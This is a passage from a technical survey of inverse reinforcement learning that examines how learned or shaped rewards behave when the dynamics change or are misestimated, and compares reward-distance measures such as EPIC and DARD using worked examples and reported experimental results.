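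In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Hao, van der Laan and colleagues start from an assumption of this kind and study how estimation errors carry over to the new environment. They assume an entropy-regularised expert in the original environment, and their main analysis treats the expert's policy as known. They estimate both environments' transition functions from recorded transitions. They then solve the equations for both environments together, whereas the simplest approach is to estimate the reward first and then plan in the new environment as if that estimate were exact. To a first approximation, solving the equations together stops errors left over from fitting the original environment's equations from affecting the values computed for the new environment, but errors from estimating the original dynamics still affect them.

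The test used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, and "no treatment" was the action with a known reward. With 2,500 episodes from the original environment and 25,000 from the new one, the joint method reduced the mean squared error of the state values from 83.4 to 6.7. Despite the more accurate values, the resulting treatment policy barely improved, and its loss relative to the best policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. With two other settings for the new policy's randomness, the loss fell by about 4% and 1%.

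These results depend on the assumption about the known action being correct. If leaving a patient untreated is worse in some states than in others, but the learner assumes it is equally good in all of them, the learned reward contains shaping from the original dynamics, and solving the equations jointly does not remove it.

If no such knowledge is available, the learner can choose the policy whose worst-case loss over all rewards that fit the data is smallest, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Suppose R₁ and R₂ are the only rewards that fit the data from the slippery grid, and moves no longer slip. An agent that always goes right loses 2 per step if R₂ is the true reward. An agent that always goes up loses 1 per step under either reward, so going up is the safer choice, although it is optimal under neither.

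Lazzati and Metelli limit rewards to values between 0 and 1. Without a limit, the candidates on the slippery grid would include rewards that make any fixed policy arbitrarily bad. The smallest worst-case loss also measures how useful the data are for the new task. If it is too large, they recommend collecting more feedback or accepting a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm estimates how strongly someone prefers one given policy to another, which is a narrower problem than planning in a new environment.

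## What goes wrong when the dynamics are estimated incorrectly?

A reward can also fail in an unchanged environment if someone designed or inferred it using a wrong estimate of the dynamics. The robot drives on the same road as the expert, but the designer or the learner misestimated the probability of slipping. Below, τ is the real transition function and τ̂ is the estimate.

### Two ways to compute a shaping term

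Designers usually apply potential shaping by adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward after the agent moves from s to s'. The environment supplies s', so they don't need a transition model that could be wrong.

A designer can also average over the next states in advance and add

γ Σ τ̂(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s).

This term depends only on the state and the action, so it removes the noise from the random choice of s'. If τ̂ is exact, the term differs from the usual one only by redistribution over next states, which doesn't change the optimal policies in that environment. If τ̂ is wrong, the difference can change them.

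Suppose the delivery robot's designer gives the Store a potential of −10 to discourage detours and doesn't know about the ice. In the designer's model, every delivery from the Store reaches the Office, so the formula adds 10 for each attempt. When the robot slips and stays in the Store, shaping based on the observed transition would add only ½ × (−10) + 10 = 5, so the model-based term is 5 too high for each failed attempt. The table gives expected returns from the Depot on the icy road.

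| Shaping | Fetching | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 4 |
| From observed transitions | 3.33 | 4 |
| From a dry-ground model | 5 | 4 |

### How much value a wrong model can cost

On average, the model-based term differs from true potential shaping by

e(s,a) = γ Σ [τ̂(s'|s,a) − τ(s'|s,a)] Φ(s').

The estimate takes some probability away from certain next states and gives it to others. The amount moved is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Moving a unit of probability changes the average potential by at most the range of Φ, its highest value minus its lowest. The error per step is therefore at most

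δ = γ × (range of Φ) × (total variation error).

Over a whole trajectory, the true shaping part telescopes as usual, and errors of at most δ per step add up to at most δ/(1−γ). The shaped reward may undervalue the best policy by that amount and overvalue another by the same amount, so an agent that optimises it loses at most 2δ/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, a potential with a range of 10 and a total variation error of 0.05, the error per step is at most 0.45 and the loss is at most 9.

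An agent can lose almost that much. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, there are two states with potentials of 10 and 0, and a coin toss decides the next state whatever the agent does. The designer estimates that action a leads to the high-potential state with probability 0.55 and action b with probability 0.45. The shaping term is then 0.45 too high for a and 0.45 too low for b. If the true reward is 0.89 for b and zero for a, adding these errors gives 0.44 for b and 0.45 for a, so the agent chooses a. It loses 0.89 at every step, or a discounted total of 8.9.

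The bound is less useful when the potential is good. A potential close to V\* can have a range of 100 if γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The same estimation error then gives a bound of 990, although no policy can lose more than 100.

If the agent also plans inside the estimated model τ̂, the model-based term doesn't change the plan, because under τ̂ it is potential shaping up to redistribution. Errors in τ̂ still make the plan worse, but they would do so equally without shaping.

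### Estimated dynamics inside a learned reward

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, put the model-based term into adversarial IRL. Fu and colleagues' version of that method contains the sampled term γh(s') − h(s). Zhan and colleagues replace it with an average over an estimated model, so the classifier's function becomes

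f(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ τ̂(s'|s,a) φ(s') − φ(s).

They argue that in a random environment, a learner needs a lot of data to work out the dynamics from single sampled transitions. Their agent trains a model of the dynamics on its own experience and uses that model to generate synthetic experience.

The shaping term provably preserves the soft-optimal policy (the best one for an entropy-regularised agent) under all transition functions, but the proof assumes that the shaping term and the Bellman equation use the same transition function. If the shaping term uses an estimate while the Bellman equation uses the real dynamics, the error e(s,a) remains.

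Two further theorems deal with that error. The first takes any reward that explains the expert under the real dynamics and shows that some reward that explains the expert under the estimated dynamics lies close to it. If ε is the total variation error, |S| the number of states and R_max the largest reward in absolute value, the two differ by at most

γ|S| ε R_max/(1−γ).

This doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the nearby reward, since many other rewards explain the expert's behavior equally well. The bound is also loose. With γ = 0.9, 20 states, ε = 0.05 and R_max = 1, it equals 9, while two rewards with absolute value at most 1 can differ by at most 2. The argument about moving probability removes the factor |S| and gives 2γεR_max/(1−γ), or 0.9.

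The second theorem bounds the difference between the expert's value in the real environment and the learned policy's value in the estimated one, with each value computed under a different reward function. This bound also shrinks to zero with ε, but it doesn't directly bound the reward the learned policy earns in the real environment.

The experiments used simulated robots learning to move. In the noisy tasks, Zhan and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the agent's interaction with the environment. They compared their method with GAIL, adversarial IRL and DAC, an imitation method that has no shaping term and reuses old experience. GAIL and adversarial IRL trained for 10 million steps, while DAC and the new method trained for 1 million. The table gives the best average return each method reached. The first three rows use 10 expert demonstrations and the last uses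 1,000.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | Adversarial IRL | DAC | Model-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, noisy | 1,786 | 1,267 | 2,092 | 1,000 | 2,408 |
| HalfCheetah, noisy | 1,567 | 369 | 464 | 10 | 889 |
| Walker2d, noisy | 3,109 | 1,263 | 1,171 | 101 | 2,509 |
| HalfCheetah, no noise | 13,499 | 3,503 | 3,238 | 10,102 | 6,510 |

The new method did best in all three noisy tasks. In HalfCheetah without noise, it did much worse than DAC, and Zhan and colleagues suggest that their model could not capture the more complicated dynamics, so its errors compounded. They tested the effect of model error separately in noisy HalfCheetah by varying the model's size and training the policy only on real experience. Larger models had smaller errors and led to higher returns, with most of the improvement between 8 and 32 units per hidden layer.

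In principle the learner could compensate for a wrong model, because R(s,a) can be any function of the state and action, including one that offsets the error in the average potential. The agent would then imitate the expert correctly, but R would contain the error and mislead anyone who reused it. The experiments don't measure this effect, because each agent works in the environment it learned in.

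They also don't show that averaging over a model beats sampling. In noisy Hopper with 1,000 demonstrations, DAC scored 2,007, the new reward without synthetic experience scored 2,695, and the full method scored 2,799. The reward therefore accounts for most of the gain over DAC, but DAC has no potential, so the gain could come from adding a potential rather than from averaging it. A direct test would replace the average potential with the sampled one and keep everything else the same.

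### Inferring a reward with the wrong model

An IRL learner needs a transition function even if it adds no shaping, because it must predict the behaviour each candidate reward would produce. If it uses an incorrect estimate τ̂ while the expert acts under τ, it can infer a reward that fails even under τ.

In the slippery grid, for example, the agent might slip diagonally 1% of the time while the learner assumes 2%. The expert's true reward is 1 for any movement to the right, −1 for any movement to the left, and 0 for moving straight up or down. A second reward gives −3 for moving straight right and 197 for slipping diagonally right, with the signs reversed for movement to the left. The table shows the average reward for trying to go right.

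| Reward | Learner's model, 2% slips | Real ground, 1% slips |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 1 |
| Second reward | 1 | −1 |

Trying to go left earns the opposite amounts, and trying to go up or down earns 0 in every case. Under the learner's model, the second reward explains the expert's behaviour as well as the true reward does. If the learner returns the second reward, an agent trained on it in the real environment goes left forever. With the correct slipping probability, the learner would have ruled that reward out.

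Skalse and Abate prove two general results of this kind. Both assume that redistribution under a given transition function doesn't change the expert's behaviour under that function. This holds for all three standard kinds of expert and for any behaviour computed from Q\*. If τ̂ differs from τ at all, there is no transition function, including τ and τ̂, under which a learner is guaranteed to find a reward with the right optimal policies (Theorem 62). The learner also isn't guaranteed to find a reward at a STARC distance below 0.5 from the true one (Theorem 73). At a distance of 0.5, the angle between the two standardised rewards is 60 degrees, which is a large error.

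Both follow from the ambiguity behind the transfer results, Theorems 52 and 53. Those theorems already rule out a guarantee when the reward is used under dynamics other than τ, even if the learner has the correct model.

Suppose someone wants to use the reward under τ, as on the grid. The demonstrations may contain enough information for this, but the learner uses it poorly because its model of the dynamics is wrong. Rewards that differ by redistribution under τ̂ fit the data equally well, yet some of them have different optimal policies under τ. Not all of these rewards can be right, and the learner cannot determine which are.

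The 0.5 figure comes from the triangle inequality. In either case, there are two rewards that the learner can't tell apart and whose STARC distance is 1 or arbitrarily close to it. If the learned reward were always within ε of the true one, those two rewards would be within 2ε of each other, so ε must be at least 0.5.

Assuming the wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational expert does less harm than assuming the wrong transition function. The learner still infers a positive multiple of the true reward (up to shaping and redistribution), which leaves the policy ordering unchanged. Skalse and Abate show that this is the only kind of error in that model of the expert that always preserves the ordering. A wrong discount factor leads to the same negative results as a wrong transition function, except in environments where actions have no effect on the next state.

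The two theorems concern the worst case over all rewards, including those with entries like 197. As with transfer, limiting the size of rewards gives some protection. If no entry exceeds 10 in absolute value, the reversal on the grid cannot happen.

### Why small errors can still cause small losses

Viano, Huang and colleagues reach a more encouraging conclusion in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020). In their setting, the true reward depends only on the state, and an expert acts optimally in one environment. A learner who knows only its own, slightly different environment tries to match how much time the expert spends in each state. Among the policies that do this, the learner chooses the most random one, and the same calculation gives it a reward function.

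Let d be the largest difference between the two transition functions for any state and action, measured as the sum of absolute differences in probability (twice the total variation distance). Their Theorem 1 compares the learned policy with the one the learner would have found if the expert had acted in the learner's own environment. In the learner's environment, the two policies' values differ by at most

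γ R_max d/(1−γ)².

With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and d = 0.1, the bound is 9 out of a possible 20. Unlike the STARC guarantee, it shrinks to zero as the mismatch does.

When the reward depends only on the state, a policy's value depends only on how much time it spends in each state. A learner that matches the time an expert from another environment spends in each state therefore achieves the same value as that expert. Without the mismatch, the learner would achieve the value of an optimal expert in its own environment. The loss is the difference between the optimal values in the two environments, which is small when the dynamics are similar.

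Their worked example has three states. From the start, action a₁ leads to a good state with a reward of 1 per step, and a₂ leads to a bad state with a reward of −1 per step. The agent then stays in that state forever. In the expert's environment, a₁ leads to the bad state 5% of the time, but in the learner's environment it never does. The expert always chooses a₁. To match how often the expert ends up in the bad state, the learner deliberately chooses a₂ 5% of the time. With γ = 0.9, this lowers the learner's value from 9 to 8.1.

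Viano and colleagues use this example to show that their bound is tight. The loss does grow in proportion to d, as the bound does, but it is only 1 − γ times the bound, so here it is 0.9 instead of 9.

If the environments are swapped, the learner can't match the expert, because the expert always reaches the good state and the learner can reach it at most 95% of the time. The paper gives a condition for when a match exists, based on the rank of a matrix, but the condition doesn't require probabilities to be non-negative. In the swapped example, it holds only because the equations have a solution in which a₂ has a negative probability.

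Theorem 1 is compatible with Skalse and Abate's results because a learner can have a good policy with a bad reward, or a bad policy with a good reward. On the grid, an agent that plans with the second reward and the learner's 2% model goes right, like the expert, because the errors in the reward and the model cancel. The reward causes trouble only when an agent optimises it under the real dynamics. In the three-state example, the learned policy is imperfect, but the learned reward still ranks the good state above the bad one, so an agent that simply maximised that reward would always choose a₁. State-only rewards also rule out the redistribution that Theorems 62 and 73 depend on.

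The bound applies to the environment the learner knows. Viano and colleagues suggest using it to find out how accurate a simulator must be when a learner builds one of the expert's environment and matches the expert inside it. If the resulting policy is then used in the real environment, the difference between the two adds a second loss.

Another proposal is a robust method, in which an opponent takes control with probability 1 − α at each step and makes the worst possible move. The learner looks for a policy whose behaviour, including these interruptions, matches the expert's. In the three-state example with α = 0.95, the opponent chooses a₂ as often as a₁ went wrong for the expert, so the learner no longer has to imitate the accidents and its loss disappears. The robust method has a weaker general bound than the ordinary one, so the evidence for it is mostly experimental.

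Those experiments used five grid environments in which the agent sometimes landed in a random cell, with a probability of up to 0.2 for the expert and up to 0.1 for the learner. The ordinary method got worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust one performed nearly as well as an agent that knew the true reward. The robust method did slightly worse than the ordinary one in some cases where the expert's environment had little noise. The main comparisons use the best of four values of α, which a learner could not pick this way without knowing the true reward. Viano and colleagues recommend setting α from a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics.

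### Measuring the distance between rewards

Training an agent on a learned reward is one way to check it, but a bad result may be caused by the training rather than the reward. Comparing the learned reward directly with a known one avoids this problem. The comparison has to ignore differences due to potential shaping and scaling, and methods vary in how much they rely on a model of the dynamics.

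Gleave and colleagues use no model. Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first replaces each reward with

R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')],

where someone chooses distributions over states and actions in advance, and S, S' and A are independent draws from them. If a potential raises R(s,a,s') by γΦ(s'), it lowers the average of γR(s',A,S') by the same amount, and Φ(s) cancels in the same way. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes, the result doesn't depend on scale, constant shifts or shaping.

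A small EPIC distance guarantees a small loss even under new dynamics, as long as the chosen transitions cover those the optimal policies would make. But the guarantee is weak in practice. With 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and equal weight on all 400 transitions, the bound on the loss is 64,000 times the distance times the size of the reward. In experiments, Gleave and colleagues found that EPIC predicted how well agents trained on a learned reward would do, and that it depended less on the choice of transitions than two simpler distances did.

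To remain valid under any dynamics, EPIC evaluates rewards on transitions that can't happen. A learned reward may be meaningless there, because the training data contained no such transitions. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws next states from a transition model. It replaces each reward with

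R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'')],

where the model generates S' from s and S'' from s'. The correlation step is the same as in EPIC. In simulated tasks with several navigating agents and with a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of agents trained on learned rewards significantly better than the alternatives, including EPIC.

DARD removes potential shaping even if its transition model is wrong. Each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, averaged over the same distribution, so the terms cancel whatever that distribution is. A wrong model affects which transitions DARD evaluates and how much weight each one gets. Even a correct model leaves some unrealistic transitions, because S'' is sampled as a successor of s' and may be unreachable from S'. Wulfe and colleagues found that learned rewards were not very sensitive to such transitions.

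Jenner and colleagues make two objections to DARD: it still evaluates some impossible transitions, and the adjusted reward may no longer be a shaped version of the original. They propose a third method, which uses a transition graph with a positive weight for every state and every possible transition. The divergence of a reward at a state s is

(1/ν(s)) × [Σ w R over transitions out of s − γ Σ w R over transitions into s],

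where ν(s) is the weight of the state and w is the weight of each transition. Among all the shaped versions of a reward, exactly one has zero divergence everywhere, and it is also the one with the smallest weighted sum of squares. To find it, one solves a system of linear equations for the potential and subtracts the shaping term.

The Yard and the Dock show how the methods differ. The original reward is 2 for each step that starts at the Dock, and γ is ½. In the table, all states and actions are equally likely and all weights are equal. The last column uses the four transitions that are possible when the door works.

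| Transition | Original | EPIC | DARD, door works | DARD, door sticks half the time | Zero divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard to Yard | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.6 |
| Yard to Dock | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Dock to Yard | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Dock to Dock | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Shaping the original reward with any potential leaves the four columns of adjusted rewards unchanged. Three of the columns are shaped versions of the original, but the column for DARD with the sticking door is not. Matching its values for the two transitions that stay in place requires potentials of 0.5 for the Yard and 3 for the Dock. With those potentials, moving from the Yard to the Dock would give 1, but the value in the column is 0.75.

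The zero-divergence method requires knowing which transitions are possible but not how probable they are, so errors in the estimated probabilities matter only if someone uses those probabilities as weights. The method's main weakness is the choice of weights, because different weights give different adjusted rewards and can give different distances. In continuous environments, what counts as equal weighting also depends on how one describes the states. Jenner and colleagues report no experiments with the method.

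None of these three methods removes redistribution over next states, so they can give a large distance between rewards that are interchangeable in a given environment. The STARC distance removes it, but this requires the correct transition function. On the grid, the STARC distance between the true reward and the second reward is 0 when calculated with the 2% model, as if the rewards were equivalent. With the real slipping probability of 1%, the distance is 1, the largest possible.
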